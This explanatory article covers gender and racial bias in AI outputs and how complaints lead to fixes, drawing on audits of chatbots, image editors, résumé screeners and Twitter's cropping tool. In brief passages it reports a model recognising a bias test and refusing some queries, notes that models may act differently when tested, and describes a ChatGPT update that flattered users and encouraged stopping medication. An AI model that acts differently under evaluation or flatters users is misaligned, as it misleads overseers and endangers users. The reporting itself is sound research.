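# Gender and racial bias in AI outputs, and what happens to users' reports of it

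## What a biased output is and the path a complaint takes

Gender and racial bias in AI outputs means that an AI system treats or depicts people differently because of their gender or race, without a good reason. It occurs in chatbots that give advice, in image generators, and in the tools employers, landlords and banks use to screen applicants. Researchers look for it with planned tests, while ordinary users mostly encounter it by accident and some complain.

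In July 2023, Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian-American who had just graduated from MIT, got what she suspected was a biased output from an image app called Playground AI. She uploaded a picture of herself in a red MIT sweatshirt and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The app returned nearly the same picture, but with lighter skin and blue eyes, which Wang described in The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* (2023) as "features that made me look Caucasian". She posted the result on Twitter, and PetaPixel's *Asian MIT Student Asks AI for a Pro Headshot, Gets Turned White* (2023) reproduces the post, dated 14 July.

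Playground's founder, Suhail Doshi, answered within two hours. He wrote that the models could not follow that sort of instruction, and that the company was "quite displeased with this" and hoped to solve the problem. When The Boston Globe later sent him questions, he asked in reply whether he should conclude that a die is loaded if he rolls it once and gets a one. Wang said that her picture might have been a blip, or that the app might have learned what "professional" looks like from photographs of mostly white people.

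Doshi had a point that one output is very little evidence of how a model generally behaves. But that is a reason to run the model again, and a company can run its own model ten thousand times far more easily than Wang can.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer image editors that anyone can download. It used 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, and gave each editor 20 instructions per portrait, such as to show the person as a chief executive or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned race or skin color. Across 5,040 results, the editors lightened the skin in 72–75% of the pictures that started from an Indian or Black face, compared with 54% for East Asian faces and 44% for White faces. AI models did the scoring. Human raters who looked at a sample saw less lightening overall but also found differences by race. The study doesn't prove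 anything about Playground's software in 2023, but it makes "just a blip" a less plausible first guess.

### Two kinds of harm

A biased output is one that differs by the gender or race of the person who asks, or of the person it describes, in a way that somebody judges unjustified. Many differences are justified. For example, a chatbot should give a pregnant woman different advice about medicines than it gives her husband.

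People disagree about which outputs count as biased, and researchers have often failed to say what they mean by the term. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many gave vague reasons, or none, for calling a system's behavior harmful. Some papers used "racial bias" for software that scored a sentence differently when the name in it sounded African American, which affects the people being written about. Others used it for software that rated tweets as more offensive when they contained features of African-American English, which affects the people writing. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

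Blodgett and colleagues sorted the harms using a now-standard distinction. *Allocative harm* comes from being refused something, or given less of it, such as a job, a loan or good advice. *Representational harm* comes from how a system depicts a group, for instance when it repeats a stereotype, demeans the group or leaves it out. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review that classifies such harms, credits Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with bringing the idea of allocative harm into machine learning. Crawford also explained the idea in a keynote that Gizmodo covered, describing a system that "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource".

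Wang's photograph is an example of representational harm from an image generator. It implied that a professional face is a white one, though Wang wasn't denied anything. A screening tool does allocative harm if it rejects an applicant because of the name on her résumé. Wang saw how close the two harms are, and wondered what would happen if a company used a similar tool to pick its most "professional" candidates.

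A chatbot's advice can cause allocative harm and repeat a stereotype at the same time. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked language models to advise job candidates on negotiating an offer, varying only the signs of the candidate's gender. In their larger experiment, which sent 80,000 queries to four models, every model recommended a lower target salary to candidates with women's names. The gap ran from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, though the queries contained no information about family. Worse advice about money is allocative harm, and the assumption that a woman wants time at home is a stereotype. Born and colleagues did not measure whether people follow the advice,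 so its effect on pay is unknown.

Researchers have more ways of measuring allocative harm than representational harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an inventory of measures for evaluating the ethics of AI systems, lists 198 that signal allocative harm and 104 that signal representational harm. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that allocative harm gets more attention partly because depictions mostly can't be quantified the way jobs and loans can.

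### Developers and deployers

The organization that builds a model or product is its *developer*, and the organization that uses it on people is the *deployer*. In Wang's case, Playground was both. Often they are different organizations, and a complaint can go to the wrong one. If a university gave its students a negotiation coach that ran on one of those four chatbot models, the university would be the deployer and could not retrain the model.

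Elii Emeghebo, a Nigerian-Australian model, took his complaint to a deployer, the suit retailer Peter Jackson, for which he had worked. He told ABC News Breakfast, in remarks that AfroTech repeats, that he walked past one of its Sydney shops and saw a picture of what he calls his "white twin", with lighter skin and eyes and a reshaped nose. He alleges that the company made the picture with AI, and he is suing the retailer, as Caldwell (2026) reports in *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company*.

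The split between developer and deployer is sharper with screening tools. Workday develops software that employers use to screen job applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. EPIC's *Tracking of Real Algorithmic Harms in California as Enforcement Continues* (2025), a list kept by a US privacy group, cites a survey in which 37% of California landlords said they followed a tenant-screening tool's recommendation without any review. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are less able to spot or prevent problems.

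### Why one output is seldom enough

Some outputs are bad on their own. Engelmann and Susser give the example of software that attaches an animal's name to a photograph of a person of a particular race. They also describe image searches that label women "smiling" or "beautiful" and men "leaders" or "engineers". None of those labels is an insult by itself, and the harm comes from the pattern across many results. When a system leaves a group out altogether, there is no offending output to point to.

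Unequal treatment nearly always shows up only when many outputs are compared. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request gets a number, and nothing about that number is sexist by itself. To see a problem, she would need the number an otherwise identical man got, and many more such pairs, because the answers would vary even if gender had no effect.

How little one case reveals is clear from a test of language models as résumé screeners. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, wrote pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the White name, and in 443 only to the Black name. The gap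 is the difference between those two counts over all the pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points in favor of White names.

That is larger than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at big American firms. But a rejected Black applicant would see only their own rejection, not the twin's answer, so they could not tell whether the name had mattered or which group the model favored.

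The direction of the bias has also changed. None of the tested screening models from 2024 or later favored White names. They showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favor of Black names. The results for gender were similar, with most of the newer models favoring women.

Whether a model is biased against women depends on the task. In tests, Llama 3.3 70B favored women when screening résumés but advised them to ask for lower salaries than men. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gender gap in résumé screening but still suggested higher salary targets for men.

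### From complaint to change

Suppose a user has noticed something real. Between that moment and a better system lie roughly nine steps.

1. Notice: a person sees an output, or learns of a decision, and suspects that gender or race shaped it.
2. Report: the person tells the developer, the deployer, a regulator or the public what went in and what came out.
3. Sorting: whoever receives the report works out what it alleges, how serious that is and who should deal with it.
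4. Reproduction: a tester runs the same input again, along with versions that change only the gender or race, to see whether the difference recurs.
5. Finding the cause: engineers trace the behavior to the training data, the later tuning, the product's built-in instructions or something else.
6. Decision: someone with the authority to do so chooses whether to fix the behavior, restrict the product or leave things alone.
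7. Change: the developer alters the model or the product around it, or the deployer stops using it.
8. Re-test: a tester repeats the earlier comparison to check that the difference has gone and that no new one has appeared.
9. Reply: someone tells the person who reported the problem what the organization found and what it did.

The order is not fixed. Wang got a reply first, before the company had announced any fix.

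*WeAudit* (2025) describes a system through which users report harmful outputs to the practitioners who build AI products. Several practitioners said they valued users' explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom. Other users had first checked whether they could understand each report. On average, about 80% of those checking a report could understand it, but dozens of reports were still hard to interpret.

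Bias can sometimes be reduced without retraining the model. Seo and colleagues added a plain description of the person's features to the start of each instruction given to the image editor that altered faces most. On a five-point scale of unwanted change in apparent race, the average score for portraits of Black people fell by 1.48 points, while the score for portraits of White people barely changed because it was already low.

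Complaints can lead to a fix quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later the company withdrew the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that likes and retweets served as a counting system by showing that many people had encountered the same fault. That fault did not involve gender or race, though. It was also unusually easy to fix because OpenAI still had the previous version, whereas a developer that has never had an unbiased model can't remove bias by restoring an old one.

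### Reports, incidents and audits

An *individual report* is one person's account of a harmful experience with a specific system. It provides useful context, because the reporter knows what they wanted and why the answer hurt, but it doesn't show how many other people were treated the same way.

An *incident* is an event recorded in a public register because an AI system allegedly caused harm, or nearly did. Two registers list Wang's photograph. The AI Incident Database's entry *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* (2023) reprints the newspaper article under Incident 593. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to gather news coverage. Its entry *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias* (2023) lists eleven articles about the picture, all stemming from a single output. The entry's machine-written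 note also presents the picture as proof of racial bias, although Wang had said she didn't want to jump to conclusions.

An *audit* is a planned examination of a system, such as the portrait, salary and résumé studies. The auditor chooses the inputs and counts all the outputs, so they can calculate what share went wrong and for whom, but only for the inputs they thought to try.

### Where the views part

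There are roughly five views on how to find bias and get it fixed. Some people favor controlled tests, which compare a system's outputs for inputs that differ only in a sign of gender or race. Others want ordinary users to probe systems deliberately, because they know of harms that a professional tester would not think to look for. Dai and colleagues are among those who would pool many individual reports about one system, which could then be tested statistically to see whether some group is harmed disproportionately. Supporters of incident registers want alleged harms recorded publicly so that developers, regulators and journalists can learn from them. And some people doubt that any of these methods will get a company to act unless the law requires it to respond.

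A person can hold several of these views at once, but the views differ on three points. The first is what counts as bias, since one person may see a gap between groups as discrimination and another may see it as an accurate picture of the world or as sensible personal advice. The second is whether good evidence is enough to make a developer change a system, or whether it takes bad publicity or a lawsuit. The third is who should collect the reports, since only the developer can fix the system, but it may prefer not to look for problems that outsiders have good reason to find.

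## The case for finding bias by controlled tests

Supporters of controlled tests treat bias as a difference in rates, such as how much more often women get a bad answer than men who ask the same thing. They measure this by asking each question many times for both groups and counting the bad answers.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) warn that nobody can draw conclusions from one or two responses. Their example looks like a textbook stereotype. They put a real user's question, "What is 44:4", to an unfinished version of GPT-4o mini. The model answered that 44:4 was a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was Melissa, but wrote about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when it was Anthony.

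The method is older than chatbots. Eloundou and colleagues trace it to a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got callbacks at a 50% higher rate than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Chatbots are much easier to test than employers because researchers can send them the same résumé a thousand times, which an employer would notice.

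### How a matched-pair test works

The salary and résumé studies were both matched-pair tests, in which the two inputs differ only in a sign of gender or race. A tester could use the same method to check whether a chatbot steers women away from the stock market.

The tester starts with a task that people bring to the chatbot, such as what to do with $5,000 in savings, and words it in several ways because a tiny change can make a gap appear or vanish. Eloundou and colleagues looked at a request for "5" projects about "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering answers shifted with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names.

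The tester then makes two versions of each request that differ only in the sign of gender or race, usually a first name. Names are convenient, but they also suggest age, religion and ethnicity, so a careful tester uses many of them. The tester sends each version to the chatbot many times, each time in a new conversation.

The tester then scores the answers. A salary or a "yes" is easy to record, but for prose the tester needs a rule to apply to every answer alike, such as marking whether it recommends buying shares. People can score a few hundred answers. Software or another language model usually scores larger sets, and the tester checks a sample by hand.

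If the chatbot recommends shares in 51% of its answers to men and 49% of its answers to women, the gap is two percentage points. The tester calculates how often a gap at least that large would occur by chance if the chatbot ignored gender. By convention, researchers call the result statistically significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time.

That convention produces false alarms when a tester makes many comparisons. Eloundou and colleagues sorted requests into 66 tasks. If a tester checked each one at the 5% level, about three would look biased even if the chatbot were fair. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, tests the most statistically significant result at 5%/66, the next at 5%/65 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

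### How many outputs it takes

The number of outputs a test needs depends mostly on the size of the gap. A common rule for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of outputs per group as:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if the gap is real. For rates of 51% and 49%:

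n = 2.8² × (0.2499 + 0.2499) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

To detect a two-point gap, the tester needs about 9,800 answers for men and another 9,800 for women. A one-point gap requires four times as many, about 39,000 per group. If the tester divides the 5% significance level by 66 to allow for 66 tasks, a two-point gap requires about 22,000 answers per group for each task.

One user's chats can't show a gap like that. If a woman and a male friend each asked the chatbot the same question 20 times, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 40 points or more, such as 70% against 30%.

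Good matching can make a test much smaller. The 9,800 figure applies when the two sets of answers are unrelated, but both halves of a pair often get the same answer, which removes a lot of the noise. In the résumé test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both names the same answer in about 94% of pairs. With that much agreement, about 1,100 pairs would be enough to detect a two-point gap.

### Which sign of gender to change

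A test detects only the bias triggered by the cue it varies, and a name may be the wrong cue. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) varied the style of the request instead. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version had features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other version omitted the hedges and tag questions and used "I" and plainer adjectives.

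The researchers sent both versions to four models that are now old: GPT-4 and smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Requests in the style associated with women tended to get less formal, easier-to-read answers with shorter words. The pattern was clearest in emails and job applications. There were only 27 resignation letters, too few to show much.

Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The name had almost no effect, while the effect of style was about as large as before. A tester who varied only the names would have found nothing wrong.

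The models weren't simply copying the style of the request. The complexity of a request explained at most about a third of the variation in the complexity of the answers. The requests in the women's style were also far more polite, yet the answers to them were no more polite than the other answers.

It is less clear that anyone got a worse answer. The measure of "sophistication" is average word length, and many managers would prefer an email with shorter words. Van Koevering, quoted in *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026), says some responses "were so bad I couldn't believe the model would suggest it", and he may be right, but readability scores can't confirm it.

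A change of style is harder to isolate than a change of name, and the rewriting may also have changed what some requests asked for. In one pair, the first version is an instruction to compose an email, and the second begins "Let's compose an email together". The model answered the second by offering to help and suggesting a basic structure, which is a reasonable reply to somebody who proposes working together. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task, so such changes probably don't explain the whole result.

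The effect also follows the style rather than the person. A man who hedges gets the plainer email too, and a blunt woman doesn't.

### What a model assumes when nobody mentions gender

A tester can also leave gender out of the prompt and see which genders the model assigns. This suits representational harm, where the concern is often that some groups are left out, though it is not a matched-pair test.

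In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and had them continue it for up to three sentences. They used seven animals, four places and two or three randomness settings, and ran each combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories. Software picked out the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 200 stories.

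| Who wrote the stories | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal in the main role. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories. The figures for human writers come from 1,327 readers of The Pudding, a data-journalism site, who completed a nearly identical story.

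Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but they compare the models' stories in all four places with human stories set only at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the fair ratio is nearer five. The models made 31.6% of the animals in those stories male, a smaller share than people did. On average, then, the models wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name where people would sometimes have written "she", and didn't add male animals to the river stories.

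In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. Outsiders can't see the training, so this is a guess, and the figures for OpenAI's models don't fit it especially well. The newer model, GPT-5.1, used neutral wording much less often than GPT-4o and made far more of its animals male.

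A parent would struggle to notice any of this. At the models' average rate, ten such stories would have an 80% chance of including no female animal. But at the human rate the chance is still about one in four, so ten stories with no female animal are only weak evidence of bias.

The test can't determine the right rate. Finkley and colleagues would like a more even spread of genders, which is a stricter standard than matching what people write.

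### How the choice of average changes the result

Findings about bias in financial advice can depend heavily on the calculations done after the test. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since followed by several newer generations. Mahajan worked independently and paid for the study personally, which shows how cheap such tests have become.

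Each request described an invented Indian person by gender, age, education, employment and other details. GPT-4o gave advice and estimated the person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. The requests didn't include what the person owned, so every figure is the model's assumption.

In the 1,404 responses that mentioned neither caste nor district, the model assigned the average man total resources of 264,700 rupees, 60.1% more than the average woman's 165,400. After the advice, the figures were 386,900 and 263,600, a gap of 46.8%.

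Those are means, and the medians are very different. The median man started with 27,000 rupees and the median woman with 25,000, a gap of 8%. After the advice, the medians were 120,000 and 100,000, a gap of 20%. The percentage gap therefore grew in the medians, although it shrank in the means. A minority of rich, older profiles pulls the means up. The model put average wealth at about 14,000 rupees for people aged 25 and 700,000 for people aged 70, and the gap between men and women was especially large at 70.

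When Mahajan added the person's district to the prompts, the gap in average starting resources fell from 60.1% to 2.5%. Mahajan thinks this is because the model relies more on gender when it doesn't know where someone lives. But judging by the study's count of prompts, the people in the district set were all the same age, while those in the gender-only set ranged from 18 to 70. Much of the drop might therefore come from leaving out older people, who had the largest gaps.

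The model estimated that people from the lower-ranked caste groups would end up with 73,000 to 114,000 rupees less, on average, than people in the "General" category. When the request gave no caste, its estimates were close to those for the General category, so leaving caste out did not make them neutral.

The wording of the advice is harder to judge. Mahajan counted keywords and found little difference in how often answers to men and women mentioned each topic. When a second language model compared the paired answers for bias, it found that men more often got advice about investing and starting businesses, and women about saving, self-help groups and working from home. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the 200 judgments they checked. Both results can be true, since an answer can mention investing only to warn against it.

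Mahajan also reports a similarity score of 0.44 for the paired answers, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary. GPT-4o would also have worded two answers to the same man differently, so the score needs to be compared with the similarity between repeated answers to the same profile, and Mahajan put each profile to the model only once.

The size of these gaps may not carry over to other models or countries. The SmarterArticles blog post *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) cites Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson's study of 33 models. They found an average gender gap of 1.8 percentage points in the share of savings that the models recommended putting into stocks.

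### Measuring effort instead of answers

All these tests score what a model writes for the user. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much reasoning a model does before it answers. They adapted psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and faces by pressing keys. Most people are faster when the sorting rule fits a common association, such as men with careers, than when it goes against one.

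Before answering, reasoning models write out intermediate steps in small chunks of text called tokens. Lee and Lai counted these tokens instead of seconds. For example, they told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", or the reverse, then gave it a single name such as Steve. They ran ten such tests, some on harmless subjects such as flowers and insects, and used 20 wordings of the question. They sent 12,920 queries to each of the three commercial models.

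OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller open models showed the same tendency in most of the tests. In the gender and race tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

It is hard to say whether this is bias in a sense that matters to users. A model can take longer over "Steve, family" and still follow the instruction correctly. Longer reasoning may even help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model matches two sets of words to groups. The score is the share of words matched stereotypically in the first set, plus the share in the second, minus 1. If a model gives 80% of the career words to men and 70% of the family words to women, it scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.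 A score of zero means no overall lean. Switching on reasoning lowered the score for some models but not all.

Lee and Lai also ran into a general problem with controlled tests, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test than it does with customers. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in Claude's reasoning, so the model often recognized the psychology test, and it refused to answer 21% of the queries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the same concern among the limits of its tests for other kinds of misbehavior. Matched pairs of ordinary requests should be less prone to this problem, because the model sees only one request from each pair, and a question about savings, for example, doesn't look like a test.

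### OpenAI's tests of its own chatbot

Developers can run matched-pair tests on their customers' real requests, which outsiders don't have. In 2024 Eloundou and colleagues used private ChatGPT chats to study "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers as if the users had different names. They did this across six models and millions of chats.

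A language model then compared the answers and judged whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Because a pair might suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John by chance, the researchers also counted the pairs that reversed the stereotype and subtracted them. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers, such as their accuracy, by gender or race.

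They also found that finished models were roughly 3 to 12 times less biased than versions that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The finished GPT-4o mini told both Melissa and Anthony that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

A rate below one in a thousand is too small for any single user to notice, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so it could still give many stereotyped answers. The results for race are less reliable than those for gender, because human raters agreed less closely with the language model's judgments on race. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study on the same chats.

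The low rate also depends on the scoring. A grader that looks for stereotypes one pair at a time could easily pass two salary suggestions that differ by 2%. Born and colleagues found gaps in advised salaries by averaging thousands of answers. Eloundou and colleagues also looked for patterns across many chats, such as simpler language for one group, but people often disagreed with the language model about those patterns. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing names can't capture differences in how groups write or what they ask about. Their method would therefore miss the effect of writing style that Van Koevering and Field later found.

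OpenAI still runs a test of this kind. Its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the safety reports published with those models, both include a first-person fairness evaluation. In the GPT-5.6 card, the section on bias takes up less than a page, while about seven pages deal with the model's written reasoning and how well people can monitor it. The card for GPT-6 Astra opens with the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, and none of them concerns gender or race, which is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what it tested.

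### The objection from personalized use

A typical test starts with an empty conversation, but many users have months of history with a chatbot that remembers them and adapts. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that tests without that history miss harms that develop as the user and chatbot interact.

Cha finds three mistaken assumptions in most tests. The first is that researchers can define harm in advance, away from real use. The second is that the same thing would harm everyone in a group. Cha cites a finding that GPT recommended *Black Panther* more often to users with names associated with Black people. One Black user might like the suggestion while another feels stereotyped, and a group average hides that disagreement. The third is that harm stays the same over time, whereas someone who at first likes getting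 recipes from their own culture may later find them reductive.

Cha doesn't think a chatbot would solve the problem by learning from enough history what each user minds, because users whom the default answers don't suit would have to do most of the correcting. They would have to put up with bad answers in the meantime, and might have to reveal more about themselves to get better ones.

Cha would rather let people flag a harmful answer during the conversation, explain why if they wish, and see how others have described similar harms. This is close to the view that ordinary users should do the testing. Cha concedes that companies could ignore or misuse such reports, and that disagreement among users is hard to turn into a measurement.

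The point about history is strong, and Eloundou and colleagues faced this problem themselves. They could replay only the first message of a chat, because a change in the chatbot's first answer may change the user's next message. A small difference at the start could grow over a long conversation, and their method would not detect it.

The best reply is that a test can include a user's history. With the user's permission, a tester could copy everything the chatbot has stored about that person, change only the name and other signs of gender in the copy, and put the same new question to both versions thousands of times. Repeating this with one week of history and then with six months would show whether the gap between the answers grows. Eloundou and colleagues published how OpenAI's models receive a user's custom instructions, so outside researchers can test any profile they like. To test whole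 conversations, a second language model could play the user, with the same goals under both names, though it may not react as a person would.

Testers can also use questions from ordinary people instead of inventing them. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 study in which Taha Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice, then gave those requests to language models.

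This answers the complaint about history better than the other two. A tester cannot learn from paired outputs whether a particular person felt demeaned by a film recommendation; somebody has to ask them. But a woman who says that a chatbot gave her worse advice because of her gender is also claiming that it would have given a man better advice, and a tester can check that with a copied history.

One limitation of copying is that it holds the history fixed, while real men and women may have different histories, with different questions and different ways of asking them. A tester could instead compare real men's accounts with real women's, but the gap would then reflect both how the chatbot treats people and what they had asked for. Some of the gap would also be justified, since a chatbot that knows a user has two small children should consider them when giving advice about savings.

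## The case for having users audit the systems

A controlled test can find only the kinds of bias that somebody thought to test for. One product team spent many months checking photo-captioning software for gender and racial bias, then learned after the launch that the software was labeling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use this case in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* to argue that ordinary users notice problems that experts miss. Someone who has never been to a mosque probably won't put one in a test set, while a Muslim user might spot the mistake on the first day.

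Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which people discovered harmful behavior in a system through ordinary use. They call this everyday algorithm auditing and define it loosely enough to include a person who notices a problem and only complains about it. In the fuller cases, someone comes across a bad output and tells other people, who propose explanations and deliberately test them, which makes it a user audit. Sometimes the company then changes something.

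Users are best placed to find outputs that are bad on their own, such as the label "gorillas" that Google Photos gave to a picture of Black people. Biases that only show up in comparisons are harder for them to find, because most users wouldn't know how to make the comparison. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, got advertisements about arrest records when she searched for her own name, then searched for many other names to show that Google treated names associated with Black people differently.

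### How users tested Twitter's cropping software

The best-documented user audit started by accident on September 18, 2020. Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a screenshot on Twitter to show that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face. The screenshot showed both men, but Twitter's preview cut out the colleague and kept Madland, who has lighter skin. Madland flipped the picture to swap their positions, and the preview showed him again.

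Twitter cropped pictures automatically to fit its feed. A model scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and the software centered the crop on the highest-scoring point.

Other users began running their own tests. One put Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the cause, so the tester swapped the men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Other people tried cartoon characters, different backgrounds and dogs. One user ran a more controlled test, with 92 comparisons of lighter- and darker-skinned faces on a plain white background, and the software favored the Black faces.

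According to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020), the company replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias but that it had more analysis to do. That October, Twitter's blog post *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* explained that the test had used 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups. With so few trials, a fair system could easily pick one group anywhere from 43% to 57% of the time, so the test would often have missed a modest bias.

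Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photographs of celebrities in pairs and recorded which person the highest-scoring point fell on. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point. The software strongly favored women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. It picked a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time. A lead that big would almost certainly have shown up in 200 trials, so sample size can't be the only reason the company had missed it. The earlier test may have used different photographs or broader groups.

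The racial gap also depended on how the researchers presented the faces. When they scored each photograph separately, before joining any, the software favored Black men over white men. Yee and colleagues suspect that contrast with the background is part of the explanation, though they describe this as speculative. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Dark skin stands out more on a white background, which would explain the results of the user's 92 comparisons.

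Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to show women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photographs of women and 100 of men, and in each group no more than three crops missed the head. Those crops usually focused on something like the number on a sports jersey. The users were therefore right about race, at least for pictures like these, but probably wrong about women's bodies.

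Yee and colleagues still saw a problem when the software cropped a woman's picture to her chest because it was aiming at a jersey number. People who see the picture don't know the reason for the crop, and the woman may feel demeaned whatever the reason. The researchers also pointed out that a system could crop out every group equally often and still make some very bad choices. They recommended letting people decide how their own pictures look. In May 2021 Twitter stopped using the software to crop standard-sized photos in its mobile feed.

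Most of the users' experiments were too small to measure anything, but they got the company to run a test it should have run earlier. Relatively few people ran experiments. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping from 10,160 people, 94% of whom posted only once. They labeled a sample by hand and trained software to sort the rest. About 69% of the tweets were mainly emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% proposed an explanation. Li and colleagues think the angry tweets also mattered, because they attracted journalists.

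### Portrait AI

Portrait AI was a phone app that repainted selfies in the style of 18th-century European portraits. From about May 2020, some users noticed that it turned people of color white, much as Playground did to Wang three years later. That is arguably a worse fault than a bad crop. The evidence was easy to find because people kept posting their portraits, but most of them were just sharing a picture and didn't mention bias.

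Li and colleagues found 1,440 relevant tweets over 20 months. Nearly three-quarters contained a portrait or other evidence, a far higher share than in the cropping case, but people hardly discussed the problem with each other. The average conversation had 1.08 tweets, compared with 12.8 for the cropping software. Few journalists covered the app and no celebrities complained about it. The developer apologized in the app's description, saying that the AI had learned mostly from portraits of Europeans and promising a fix "soon". The problem remained when Li and colleagues published their study in 2023.

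Li and colleagues don't establish why so few users objected. Some may have thought that a paler face was part of the style. Portrait AI was also harder to test than the cropping software, where anybody could post two faces and see at once which one was cropped out. A user of the app saw one altered face, usually their own, and would have needed to compare it with the app's portraits of white people.

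### Tools that organize the work

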